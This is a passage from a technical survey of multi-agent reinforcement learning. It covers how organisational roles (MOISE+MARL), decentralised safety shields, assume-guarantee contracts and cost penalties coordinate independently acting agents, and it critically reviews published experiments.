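|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

At hardness 1 this is the masked softmax. At hardness 0.8, the mask is active in a random 80 per cent of steps, and the server chooses freely in the rest. If the full penalty is 2, the server loses 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 each time it uses the board. The penalty never applies at hardness 1, because the server cannot take the forbidden action, and it has zero weight at hardness 0.

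Now suppose the server must carry out the mission "serve" and may also carry out the mission "fetch clean plates". Each mission's goal has a bonus of 3, and ε is 0.1. The obligation has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, so a delivery adds 30. The permission has a weight of 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91, so fetching plates adds about 2.7.

An obligation is therefore a permission with a larger bonus, 11 times as large when ε = 0.1 and 101 times as large when ε = 0.01. The server can still neglect its duty if something else earns more reward, and the framework does not certify that it will fulfil an obligation. In MOISE+, a permission leaves an agent free to take on a mission, while in MOISE+MARL it gives the agent a bonus for reaching the mission's goals.

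These bonuses do not have the form of potential-based shaping, so they can change which joint policies are best. Read literally, the formula adds the bonus again at every later step, because a delivery stays in the history once it has happened. A designer can avoid this by writing a pattern that matches only the latest events, but agents may then repeat a rewarded sequence without advancing the task.

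### Two opposite rules for hardness

The paper's prose and its formal definition of the value function conflict on the effect of hardness, ch. In the prose, the agent must choose from its role's actions whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below ch. In the definition, the agent can choose from the full set of actions in that case. When ch is 1, the random number is always below it, so the agent is confined to its role at every step under the prose description but never under the formal definition.

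The weight of the penalty differs in the same way. It is ch in the prose and 1 − ch in the definition, so replacing ch with 1 − ch turns one into the other. The contradiction remains in the version that Soulé and colleagues published in the AAMAS 2025 proceedings.

The experiments fit the prose description, which the formula and the kitchen example above also use. In Overcooked, agents never broke their roles at hardness 1. At hardness 0 they broke them at a rate of 7.1 per cent, the same as agents without any specification, which would be expected if a role with zero hardness has neither a mask nor a penalty. Programming the framework from the formal definition would reverse this, so roles would have no effect at the setting meant to be strictest.

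Under the prose version, even a soft role can break a tie. Suppose A's role in the depot is to fetch and B's is to guard, both with hardness 0.2 and no penalties, and each robot picks either job with equal probability when free to choose. B then guards with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. When A is free to choose, it earns 6 on average by fetching and 4 by guarding, so it learns to fetch. B learns to guard for the same reason. As long as the hardness is below 0.5, A guarding and B fetching is still an equilibrium of their free choices. Above 0.5, each robot's assigned job is its best choice whatever the other freely chooses.

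### Results in four environments

Soulé and colleagues tested the framework in four simulations. In Predator-Prey, several predators hunt together, with goals such as capturing the prey or blocking its escape. Overcooked is the kitchen game. In the warehouse, transporters and inventory managers supply goods to the places that need them. In the cyber-defence simulation, agents protect a drone swarm's network against attack.

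They first trained teams without a specification, using MAPPO, QMIX, MADDPG and COMA. MADDPG trains a deterministic policy for each agent with the help of global information, and COMA estimates how much each agent's action contributed to the team's reward. For each environment, they kept the algorithm that produced the highest reward and used it to train a new team with a full specification at hardness 1. They ran every combination of algorithm and environment five times in parallel.

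| Environment | Algorithm | Reward without specification | Reward with | Violations without | Violations with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | MADDPG | 200.1 | 245.8 | 12.3% | 0% |
| Overcooked | MAPPO | 348.2 | 391.2 | 7.1% | 0% |
| Warehouse | QMIX | 257.4 | 307.1 | 7.8% | 0% |
| Cyber-defence | COMA | 162.4 | 188.9 | 12.2% | 0% |

Rewards rose by 12 to 23 per cent and varied less from episode to episode. In Overcooked, for example, the standard deviation fell from 15.6 to 10.4. Scores for convergence speed and for robustness under difficult conditions improved in all four environments.

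Soulé and colleagues conclude that MADDPG and MAPPO suit the framework better than QMIX, which they describe as less stable. The results give little support for this. With a specification, QMIX's reward had a lower standard deviation than MADDPG's (13.8 against 15.2). QMIX also matched the written specification more closely, with a consistency score of 0.88 against 0.81. However, the figures come from different environments, so they provide little evidence about how the algorithms compare.

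### Roles without missions

To find out what the missions contribute, Soulé and colleagues also trained teams with roles but no missions. They call this version AGR+MARL, after Agent/Group/Role, an older organisational model without explicit goals. They report results for it in three of the environments. The table compares its rewards with those of the other teams.

| Environment | No specification | Roles only | Roles and missions |
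|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-Prey | 200.1 | 208.4 | 245.8 |
| Overcooked | 348.2 | 348.9 | 391.2 |
| Warehouse | 257.4 | 278.6 | 307.1 |

In Overcooked, roles alone raised the reward by 0.7, which is negligible compared with a standard deviation of more than 10. Missions account for nearly all of the gain in Overcooked, about four fifths in Predator-Prey and a little over half in the warehouse.

This fits poorly with the simplest version of the organisational argument, which is that teams mainly lack a division of labour. If that were so, roles alone should have helped most in the kitchen, where the jobs depend heavily on one another. The unconstrained cooks may already have divided the work reasonably well, in which case specifying roles would have added little. The missions, by contrast, rewarded the cooks for intermediate steps, which is the familiar benefit of reward shaping.

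Part of the gain may also come from how the reward was counted. The wrapper adds the goal bonuses to the reward, and Soulé and colleagues do not specify whether the reported totals include them. If they do, teams with missions would score higher even if they served no more dishes. The paper describes the total as a measure of how well a policy achieves the environment's goals, which suggests that the bonuses were left out.

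### Measuring organisational fit

A reward cannot show whether a team has roles, so Soulé and colleagues developed a second measure. Organisational fit is the degree to which a team's behaviour resembles that of an organisation with stable roles and goals. They estimate it with a method called TEMM, which analyses recordings of trained agents:

1. It groups agents whose histories share a long common sequence of observations and actions, and treats each group as a role.
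2. It looks for situations that successful teams pass through again and again, and treats these as goals. Sets of goals that the same agents reach become missions.
3. It measures how far the agents' actual behaviour departs from the inferred roles and goals. A smaller distance means a better fit.

The scores roughly doubled with a full specification, from 0.48 to 0.91 in Overcooked and from 0.43 to 0.87 in Predator-Prey. They reached only 0.58 and 0.56 with roles alone.

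TEMM infers roles from a set of agents and then scores how well those same agents fit the roles. A high fit therefore shows that the agents behave in regular, distinguishable ways, but not whether the pattern is good. Masks make behaviour more regular almost by definition, so a rise in the score is unsurprising. A separate consistency score, which compares the inferred organisation with the one the designer wrote, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

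The method also depends on its users' judgement. Soulé and colleagues tuned its clustering settings by hand, and they recommend inspecting the inferred roles and removing any that look spurious. Their argument for the score's validity is partly circular, because they take the difference in fit between teams with and without a specification as a sign that the score works, then use the score to show that the specification works. As one check that doesn't rely on the score, they watched recordings of environments such as Predator-Prey and found that agents behaved as their roles required.

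### How strong is the evidence?

The zero violation rate is the least informative result, because the mask at hardness 1 makes violations impossible. Teams without a specification had a violation rate of only 7 to 12 per cent, which suggests that the written roles were undemanding or close to what the task required anyway.

The choice of comparison is a more serious weakness. Soulé and colleagues present their framework as going further than shielding and constrained policy optimisation, because those methods usually deal only with safety. But the researchers did not train any teams with those methods, or with ordinary masks or reward shaping. The teams without a specification had to learn everything from the reward, while the others received rules and intermediate goals from people who understood the task. The results show that this knowledge helped, but not that it helps more as a set of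 roles and missions than as a shaping term or a plain list of forbidden actions.

Soulé and colleagues acknowledge a potential bias because they wrote the rules to cover every observation the agents could make, which designers may not be able to do in practice. A real kitchen or network will eventually produce a situation that no rule anticipates, and a role at hardness 1 could then forbid the one useful response. Soulé and colleagues also expect the framework to struggle where roles are unclear or change over time. They warn that it may not scale easily, and their preliminary measurements suggest that training time grows almost in proportion to the number of constraints.

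LCIS's *PhD Defence “On the Organisation of a Multi-Agent Cyberdefense System”* (2025), an announcement by a French laboratory, reports that Julien Soulé's doctoral thesis later extended the approach to a drone swarm, a company's infrastructure and a system of microservices, and found improvements in resilience, adaptability and autonomy. The comparison was with centralised approaches, so it does not fill the gap either.

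### What the translation leaves out

MOISE+MARL uses only the roles, missions, permissions and obligations of MOISE+. Soulé and colleagues regard the links and compatibilities between roles as already contained in the roles, and argue that goals and missions are enough to represent the plans, the head counts and the agents' preferences. This simplifies the mathematics but removes much of what S-Moise+ used to coordinate a team.

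In the football attack, S-Moise+ makes the winger's run available only once a teammate has completed the pass, because the OrgManager tracks the whole plan. In MOISE+MARL, each guide depends only on one agent's own history. A designer can write a rule that tells the winger to run after seeing the pass, but the rule won't work if the winger can't see it. MOISE+MARL also has no authority link that would let a player with a better view tell the winger to go.

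MOISE+MARL leaves head counts to the designer, who assigns the jobs before training and must make sure that each has someone to do it. S-Moise+, by contrast, would refuse a second fetcher in the depot. The paper's definition gives every agent a different role, although the example in the code repository gives one role to two agents. Neither the paper nor the code includes a procedure for changing roles. If the robot that fetches breaks down, the other goes on guarding, and at hardness 1 it cannot do anything else.

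MOISE+ does not require roles to stay fixed. The earlier paper *Using the moise+ for a cooperative framework of multi-agent system's reorganisation* tested the model in robot football, where a special group of agents could change the team's organisation during play and used reinforcement learning to choose the new one. Soulé and colleagues name roles that evolve during training as a goal for future work. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), a system of language-model agents, a lead agent decides at the start of each task how many specialists to use and what their roles should be.

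### A language for masks and rewards

Every instruction in MOISE+MARL reaches the agents as a mask, a penalty or a bonus. The framework gives designers a language for deciding what the masks and rewards should contain, and a record of why they are there, but it does not add a fourth place where a designer can limit a team. The follow-up paper *Assisting Multi-Agent System Design with MOISE+ and MARL* describes the task as a constrained optimisation problem in which the agents maximise reward while respecting their roles and goals.

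This weakens the criticism that masks and rewards cannot distribute roles. They can hold agents to any division of labour that a designer has worked out, but they do not work out the division themselves. In the depot, a different mask for each robot is enough to divide the work. The organisational view is right that working out the division needs separate attention, though the experiments have not shown that MOISE+ is the best way to do it.

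A language is useful if it saves designers work or prevents mistakes. The follow-up reports less manual design effort and teams that meet their requirements, which are more relevant to the language's usefulness than a higher reward. An earlier version of the approach relied on the language even more heavily. In *A MARL-based Approach for Easing MAS Organization Engineering*, Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) used training to discover a promising organisation, which engineers would then write down and program by hand. They preferred hand-written agents for sensitive environments because trained agents may behave unexpectedly.

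A readable specification can still be wrong. If the kitchen's designer forgets to let any role pick up plates, all three cooks can follow their roles perfectly and never serve a meal. MOISE+MARL checks each agent against its own role, but not whether the roles together achieve the designer's goal for the team.

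## Can a rule about the team be split into rules for its members?

Safety masks, like the roles in MOISE+MARL, apply to one agent at a time, although the danger may come from a combination of different agents' actions. A shared shield can check combinations, but agents that act without communicating each need their own mask. The designer has to derive these masks from a rule about the whole team.

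### Masks permit every combination

Let Mᵢ be the set of actions that agent i's mask permits in state s. The agents choose separately, so the team may end up with any combination of permitted actions. The masks keep the team safe only if:

M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₙ ⊆ Safe(s)

The left side contains every combination that takes one action from each mask, and Safe(s) is the set of safe joint actions. With two agents, the joint actions form a table. One agent's mask selects rows and the other's selects columns, and every cell where they cross must be safe. The safe cells in a table do not always form such a block.

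In the two-agent example from Adalat and colleagues, only (1, 1) is unsafe, and the team earns the most from (1, 0).

| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | safe | safe |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | safe and best | unsafe |

A cautious designer permits an action only if it is safe whatever the teammate does. Neither agent may then choose action 1, because the other might choose it too. This leaves only (0, 0) and rules out two other safe combinations, one of which is the best. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same three safe combinations to warn of the opposite mistake. If each agent may take any action that is safe with at least one choice by its teammate, both may choose action 1, and the team can end up in the unsafe combination (1, 1).

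The designer can do better by letting agent 1 choose freely and holding agent 2 to 0, which permits (0, 0) and (1, 0). Swapping the two masks permits (0, 0) and (0, 1). No pair of masks permits all three safe combinations and blocks (1, 1), because masks that allow both (1, 0) and (0, 1) let each agent choose 1.

In the depot that must never be left unguarded, cautious action masks make both robots guard all the time. This keeps the depot safe, but the team earns no reward.

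Giving each member a separate mask can rule out more safe joint actions in larger teams. If at most one of ten robots may enter a doorway at a time, there are 11 safe joint actions, since either nobody enters or one of the ten does. Only one robot's mask can allow "enter", because if two did, both robots could enter together. This leaves the team with at most 2 of the 11 safe joint actions.

### When the only safe mask is a job

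Suppose the depot's owner forbids the robots from choosing the same job. The only safe joint actions are then "A fetches and B guards" and "A guards and B fetches". Cautious masks are empty, because either job is unsafe if the other robot picks it too. A mask also can't allow a robot both jobs, because one of those jobs would match a job the other robot's mask allows. The only usable masks therefore allow each robot a single job, different from the other's.

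If five robots must cover five jobs, there are 120 safe assignments, and any usable set of masks permits exactly one of them. A mask can therefore encode a role, but the rule doesn't determine which robot should hold it, so that choice must come from elsewhere. The masks can vary by state, for example so that the robot nearest the shelf fetches, but then somebody has to write or compute that preference.

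The limit arises because the agents choose independently, and it would exist without masks. When agents choose independently, a joint action can occur whenever each agent has some chance of choosing its part. Robots that never pick matching jobs must therefore each pick one job with certainty in a given state, however they were trained. A shared signal, such as a dispatcher's coin flip, removes the limit.

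If the map is divided instead of the team, as in the factored shields of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, agents in the same block still share a shield. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents can get stuck at the borders, where neighbouring shields lack information about each other and reject safe moves. In their design, shields merge when agents come close and split when the agents move apart. Brorholt and colleagues object that these shields look only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they do not guarantee safety indefinitely.

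### Growing masks from one safe choice

In 2022, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to turn a centralised shield into one mask per agent. For each state of the shield and each observation, their algorithm does the following:

1. It picks an arbitrary safe joint action and gives each agent a mask that contains only its own part.
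2. It takes another action of one agent and lists the new combinations that this action would create with the other agents' current masks.
3. It adds the action to the mask if all the new combinations are safe, and otherwise rejects it.
4. It repeats this for every remaining action of every agent.

Suppose the algorithm starts from (0, 0) in the two-agent example. If it checks agent 1 first, it adds action 1, because (1, 0) is safe. It then rejects action 1 for agent 2, because that would allow (1, 1). Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the "right of way". If the algorithm checks agent 2 first, agent 2 gets the right of way and the team can no longer choose (1, 0). The algorithm does not use rewards, so it keeps the best joint action only by chance. In the depot that forbids matching jobs, it cannot add anything to its starting pair, so the arbitrary choice of that pair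 determines which agent does which job.

A shield's restrictions may also depend on earlier events. Each agent then has to keep its own record of these events, and the records must match even though agents can't see their teammates' actions. Melcer and colleagues imagine several agents that each control a water valve. Water flows irregularly through an open valve, so an agent that sees no flow can't tell whether a teammate has closed a valve. The algorithm therefore also rejects actions that would leave an agent unable to determine the shield's next state.

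Melcer and colleagues prove that the resulting masks enforce the central shield. If a central shield exists, the method always produces usable masks, because it needs only one safe joint action per state. The masks are as permissive as possible if the central shield's permissions already divide into independent permissions for each agent and its memory is never ambiguous.

In a test of the method, two agents had to swap places on the four maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used. Each agent had five actions, giving 25 joint actions. The central shield permitted 23.30 of them on average, and the separate masks permitted 22.07. This small average difference understates how much the masks restrict the agents when they are close together, which is when the choice matters, because agents that are far apart rarely need to coordinate.

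Agents with either kind of shield never collided, while unshielded agents on one map averaged 12.3 violations per 100 test episodes. Melcer and colleagues found no consistent difference in reward between the two shields. With random starting positions, however, agents with separate shields earned less than agents with a shared one on three of the four maps. On the Pentagon map, for example, they earned 80.3 rather than 88.4.

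In another task, two particles with momentum had to avoid colliding or drifting too far apart. When they could see only their relative positions and started at random, they scored 80.5 with separate masks, 70.8 with the central shield and 33.2 with no shield. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) suggests that central shielding may lose its advantage because each learner faces rules that seem to keep changing. A central shield may permit an agent's action at one moment and forbid it at the next because of something a teammate did, whereas a separate mask depends only on what the agent itself observes.

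The 2022 method starts from a central shield, so it has the same problems, including size. The central shield for the two agents on the maps had 71,130 states before simplification. Melcer and colleagues also report that several versions of their environment models contained "subtle but serious bugs". In *Pure Past Action Masking for Safe Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Luchi (2025) also splits a central mask into individual ones and proves that they preserve safety, for rules that refer to what has happened so far.

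### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues do without the central shield. They compute a small shield for each agent and let agents rely on one another's promises. This technique, assume-guarantee reasoning, comes from software verification. The notation ⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩ means that component C guarantees G as long as assumption A holds. For three agents, the proofs form a chain:

- ⟨nothing⟩ agent 1 ⟨G₁⟩
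- ⟨G₁⟩ agent 2 ⟨G₂⟩
- ⟨G₁ and G₂⟩ agent 3 ⟨G₃⟩

If the three guarantees together imply the team's rule, the three shields enforce it without any communication.

Brorholt and colleagues' main example is a line of cars, each of which must stay within 200 metres of the car in front without hitting it. A car cannot prevent a crash from behind, which would bring it to a standstill and leave it unable to control its distance to the car in front. So no shield for that car alone can guarantee the rule, even if the car can see what is behind it. They solve this by starting at the back. The last car's shield guarantees that it will not hit the car ahead. The shield for that car relies on this guarantee and provides the same one to the next car, and so on up the line.

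Separate shields take far less time to compute than a central one. Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for two controlled cars behind a leader, but stopped after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. When they cut the maximum distance to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full distance, they computed a single local shield in 6.5 seconds and reused it for nine controlled cars.

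The promises also make training easier. Once no car can be hit from behind, each car's situation depends only on the cars ahead, so the cars can learn one at a time from front to back. Brorholt and colleagues call this cascading learning. They measured cost by the total distance between cars, so a lower cost meant a tighter line:

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Shielded cars acting at random | 71,871 |
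| Shielded cars with cascading learning | 26,435 |
| Best unshielded MAPPO run | 16,854 |

The best MAPPO cars kept the line tighter by driving very close together, at the risk of a crash. Most MAPPO runs did far worse because of the penalties for unsafe states. In cascading learning, each agent minimises only its own distance, so the total distance may be higher than necessary.

In a second test, ten units of a chemical plant supplied one another and two outside consumers. One unit's external supplier might not provide enough on its own to meet demand, so the unit's shield relied on a guarantee that earlier units would not run empty. The shields took less than a second to compute. Cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 291 for the best unshielded MAPPO agents.

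The promises must have an order, because circular promises are generally unsound. Suppose robot A promises to keep clear as long as robot B does, and B promises to keep clear as long as A does. If both stop keeping clear at once, the team is in danger, but neither robot has broken its promise.

A road or a pipeline suggests a natural order for its agents, but two identical robots have none. In the depot that forbids matching jobs, A could promise to fetch and B could rely on this and guard, or the other way round. Before they start, the agents need what Brorholt and colleagues describe as an agreement on "who does what". The researchers wrote the promises by hand and call finding them "an art".

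### Promises checked together

Adalat and colleagues use contracts that contain one obligation per agent, written in temporal logic. They check all the obligations at once, which allows agents to rely on each other in a circle. In the two-agent example, the obligation "agent 2 always chooses 0" makes it safe for agent 1 to choose 1, which recovers the best joint action.

The software certifies a contract on two conditions. The obligations must together imply the team's rule, and separate masks must be able to uphold all of them from the start. To check the latter, the software combines the environment with an automaton for each obligation, much as in ordinary shield synthesis. It then shrinks the set of acceptable states:

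- W₀ contains every combined state.
- Wₖ₊₁ contains the states that break no obligation and have non-empty masks M₁, …, Mₙ whose every combination leads only to states in Wₖ.

Because there are finitely many states, the set eventually stops shrinking. The software certifies the contract if the starting state is in the resulting fixed point, W. Each state in W has a set of masks for the agents.

The soundness theorem follows by induction. The team starts in W. Every combination of actions that the masks permit leads to another state in W, whatever the environment does, so the team never leaves W. No state in W breaks an obligation, and the obligations together imply the team's rule. The circular promises don't invalidate the proof, because it considers what all the masks permit together and never assumes that any one agent meets its obligations.

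When a state has several suitable sets of masks, the software chooses larger masks and breaks any remaining tie by the order in which it lists the actions. If the only obligation on each agent in the example were to uphold the team's rule, this order would decide which of them had the right of way. A more specific obligation would decide it instead, and the software can choose between such obligations by their effect on reward.

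### Letting reward choose the contract

Before training, the software searches through candidate contracts and collects the certified ones in a library. During training, a selector treats this as a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown payoffs. It runs one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes while the agents learn under its masks, records the team's average return and picks the next contract. Once it has tried them all, it chooses the contract C with the highest value of:

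μ_C + β √(log(1 + N) / N_C)

μ_C is the contract's average return, N_C is the number of blocks it has run, and N is the total number of blocks, with a minimum of 1. Older blocks count for less because the agents keep improving. The second term favours contracts with few recent trials, and β sets its weight.

Suppose A is the faster fetcher in the depot where the robots may not take matching jobs. "A fetches and B guards" has averaged 9 over four blocks, and the reverse has scored 8.5 in its only block. With β = 1, the values are 9 + 0.67 = 9.67 and 8.5 + 1.34 = 9.84. The reverse has the higher value, so the selector tries it again before settling on the better division. The robots obey the owner's rule throughout, because the selector uses only certified contracts and switches only between episodes.

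In this example, the selector does assign the roles, but it can choose only from the library. Adalat and colleagues prove that if some contract in the library permits the best safe policy overall, then the best policy across the library is that policy. A library meets this condition if, for example, it includes a contract whose masks leave each agent only its optimal action in every state the team reaches. Such a contract already contains the solution, so the theorem does not guarantee that a practical search will find a good contract. There is also no proof that the selector converges on the best contract in the library.

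### Trains, shelves and pressure plates

Adalat and colleagues tested contract shielding in six environments with two or three learning agents each:

| Environment | The team's rule | Contracts considered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 |
| Connector | Keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| Flatland | No train gets into a deadlock | 4,097 | 337 |
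| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempts to load food | 4,097 | 390 |
| RWARE | Give way to robots with requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | Keep the runner's way back open | 2 | 1 |

The search covered as many as 12,001 contracts in one environment and certified as many as 390 in another. In Car Platoon, fewer than one in 500 candidate contracts passed.

Pressure Plate is the clearest example of how a promise between agents can make a mask less restrictive. Two holders keep doors open by standing on plates, and a runner passes through the doors to a goal. Until someone reaches the goal, the runner must always have a way back. If the runner's mask must be safe whatever the holders do, it has to keep the runner out of the doorways, because a holder might step off its plate. The certified contract requires each holder to stay on its plate, so the mask can let the runner through.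 These promises work like the obligations in MOISE+, except that the masks enforce them.

This division of labour came from the environment, which already assigned each holder to a plate and rewarded it for going there, and not from the contract. The search also covered only two contracts. Pressure Plate is therefore evidence that masks can hold agents to complementary roles, but not that the search can discover those roles.

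In the RWARE warehouse, an empty robot must not stay in front of a robot that is carrying a requested shelf. Whether it gets out of the way depends on how both robots move in the same step. In some states, none of the empty robot's actions is safe against every move by the carrier, so a cautious mask would block them all. Contract shielding still found usable masks by checking the two robots' obligations together. None of the contracts it kept for this task added obligations to the original rule, so the benefit seems to come from the joint check.

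According to Adalat and colleagues, no factorised shield exists for the main rule in RWARE, Connector or Pressure Plate. Where ordinary factorised shields were available, contract shielding earned more reward than they did, and almost as much as a shielded system that controlled all the agents centrally. The researchers ran each setting three times.

When Adalat and colleagues say there is "no factorised shield", they mean that no masks are safe against every possible teammate action. Melcer and colleagues' 2022 method chooses the masks together, growing them from an arbitrary safe choice, so it can find safe masks whenever a central shield exists and the agents share the same safety information. Adalat and colleagues did not include this method among their baselines, so their experiments show that contracts beat cautious masks, but not that they beat masks chosen together.

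The selector did not always help either. In the foraging task, Adalat and colleagues set β to 0 because the library contained contracts that were safe but earned little, and trying them repeatedly slowed learning. Contract shielding took no longer to train than ordinary shielding, not counting the time needed to build the library.

As with any shield, the guarantee depends on the model, and here the model must be finite. Each agent must be able to work out its own mask from the current contract and its own observations. During training, the agents must also periodically agree on which contract is active.

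### When agents see different things

An agent that can't tell two states apart must use the same mask in both. Melcer and colleagues (2024) give an example with two agents and two actions, a₀ and a₁. The agents must choose the same action in state s₀ and different actions in state s₁, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart.

If the masks restrict agent 1 to a₀, agent 2 has to choose a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁, which it can't do. If the masks restrict agent 2 to a₀ instead, agent 1 can adapt, and the team is safe. Here the agent with less information should have the fixed job, and the other should adjust. In the depot, this would be a reason to make a robot with poor sensors the guard.

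A choice of masks in one state can therefore rule out a choice in another, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues translate the problem into logical constraints and pass them to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. The solver must pick one set of masks per state and leave every agent at least one action for every observation. The general problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always determine whether suitable masks exist. Their algorithm always finishes, but it sometimes fails to find a solution that exists.

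They tested it in a game called Flashlight. Two agents on a grid must keep moving and can see only adjacent squares. Each has a flashlight that reveals the other agent within five squares for one step and then needs to recharge. These are the average rewards on a 6 × 6 grid, with violations per 100 episodes in brackets for agents without a shield:

| Recharge time | Separate masks | Separate masks with one step of memory | Central shield | No shield |
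|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

Staying safe without communication hurts performance more as the agents see each other less often. Memory helps because a teammate that an agent has just seen can't have gone far.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Yang and Yoshida, makes more use of memory. The designer writes a process, with branches and loops, that specifies which states may follow which. Software turns the process into a shield for each agent. Each shield keeps a list of the situations that fit the agent's observations so far, and permits only actions that are safe in all of them.

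In the simplest example, two blind agents must pass each other to reach their targets. A mask based on the current observation cannot help, because the observation never changes. The designer instead writes a sequence of three safe positions for the team, which settles in advance who moves when. The agents can follow it without sight by keeping track of the step they have reached, and both arrive without colliding.

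For larger tests, Yang and Yoshida used a general process that permits as many safe moves as their method allows. The agents moved on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles and seven free cells, choosing at random from the permitted actions.

| Agents | How far they see | All reached targets | Shield failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 92.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | Nothing | 29.5% | 32.5% |
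| 3 | 2 cells | 53.3% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 25.6% | 41.4% |

Without a shield, 72.7 per cent of runs with two agents and 96.9 per cent of runs with three ended in a collision, while no shielded run did. But a shield fails when it can't find an action that is certain to be safe, which happened in two out of five runs with three short-sighted agents. A factory robot would still have to do something at that moment. A stricter process never failed, but it mostly kept the agents in place, and at most 5.5 per cent of its runs on this grid reached the targets.

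### Contracts that name no agent

Some designers accept a high probability of success instead of certainty. *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2023) translates each component's assumptions and guarantees into rewards, then combines the components' probabilities of success into a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its specification.

In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) use probabilities to decide which agents do what. The designer describes the team's task as a sequence of events, with any alternative routes. Their software splits the task into contracts for single events, such as "press the blue plate". Each contract sets a time limit and a required probability of success but does not name an agent.

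An optimiser then searches for the assignment of contracts that needs the least further improvement for the team to reach its target. If a contract requires success 97 per cent of the time, and the knight currently manages 90 per cent and the king 40, the optimiser would tend to choose the knight, which needs 7 more percentage points where the king needs 57. The chosen agents train, the software tests them again, and the optimiser revises the assignment.

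In the demonstration, three agents that moved like a chess king, knight and rook had to open gates so that the king could reach a throne. The optimiser first assigned the king to press a plate, which it managed only 1 per cent of the time. The optimiser then switched the team to another route and reassigned two events on that route to the knight. The team completed the maze in the recorded run. In three other tasks, the method succeeded in every final test across five training runs.

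The method assigns roles by measured ability, which settles the question the masks left open. However, its team-level guarantee is only as good as its success rates, which are estimated from test runs. It also avoids the hardest part of the depot problem, where two agents must choose jobs at the same moment, because the team carries out one event at a time and agents without a part in it stay idle. Klukas and Neary leave simultaneous contracts to future work.

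## Can penalties coordinate agents that choose independently?

A mask blocks an agent's action whatever its teammates do. A penalty is more flexible because it leaves every action available and lowers the team's reward only when a bad combination of actions occurs. A Lagrange multiplier can set the size of the penalty, but the penalized problem is guaranteed to have the same optimal value as the constrained one only if strong duality holds, which it may not when agents choose independently.

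### Why a price is enough for one agent

Let L(π, λ) again be the reward minus λ times the amount by which the cost exceeds the budget. The best reward within the budget is the primal value:

P\* = max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

Swapping the order gives the dual value, which is the lowest upper bound that any price can provide:

D\* = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ)

D\* is never below P\*, and strong duality means that they are equal. In *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) prove that strong duality holds for a single agent with an unrestricted policy, even though the problem is not convex. If the policy is a neural network, a flexible enough network makes the difference between D\* and P\* as small as desired. Adjusting penalty weights can therefore produce the same trade-offs between reward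 and safety as adjusting the limits, although the right weight is still hard to guess.

Suppose an agent can choose a safe action that earns 3 or a risky one that earns 4 but incurs a cost of 1, and its average cost may not exceed a budget of 1/2. It does best by taking each action half the time, which earns 3.5 on average. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, both actions are worth 3, and adding back the penalty times the budget gives a dual value of 3.5. The penalty makes the agent indifferent between the actions, but the agent must still mix them in the right proportion. A lone agent can always do this by flipping a coin.

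### A game with no correct price

Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, give the same problem to a team. Two agents each choose action 1 or 2 and share these rewards:

| | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 3 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 2 | 4 |

Only (2, 2) has a cost, which is 1, and the budget is again 1/2. If the agents choose action 2 with probabilities p and q, independently of each other, their expected reward and cost are:

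R = 3 − p − q + 3pq and C = pq

For a given cost pq = k, the reward is highest when p + q is smallest, at p = q = √k. The reward is then 3 − 2√k + 3k. As k increases, this falls and then rises, so the best value within the budget is at either k = 0 or k = 1/2. The reward is 3 at k = 0 and 4.5 − √2, or about 3.09, at k = 1/2. The best independent policy is therefore for each agent to choose action 2 with probability √½, or about 0.71.

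Now suppose the designer charges a price λ per unit of cost. The expected reward after the charge is linear in each agent's probability, so some combination of fixed actions is always among the best. Mismatches earn only 2, which leaves (1, 1), worth 3, and (2, 2), worth 4 − λ. The upper bound is:

max(3, 4 − λ) + λ/2

It is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 3.5. The dual value thus exceeds the primal value by about 0.41. These are the rewards after the charge at three prices:

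| Price | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | Best independent policy within budget | What the team prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.84 | (2, 2), which is over budget |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.59 | either of the two |
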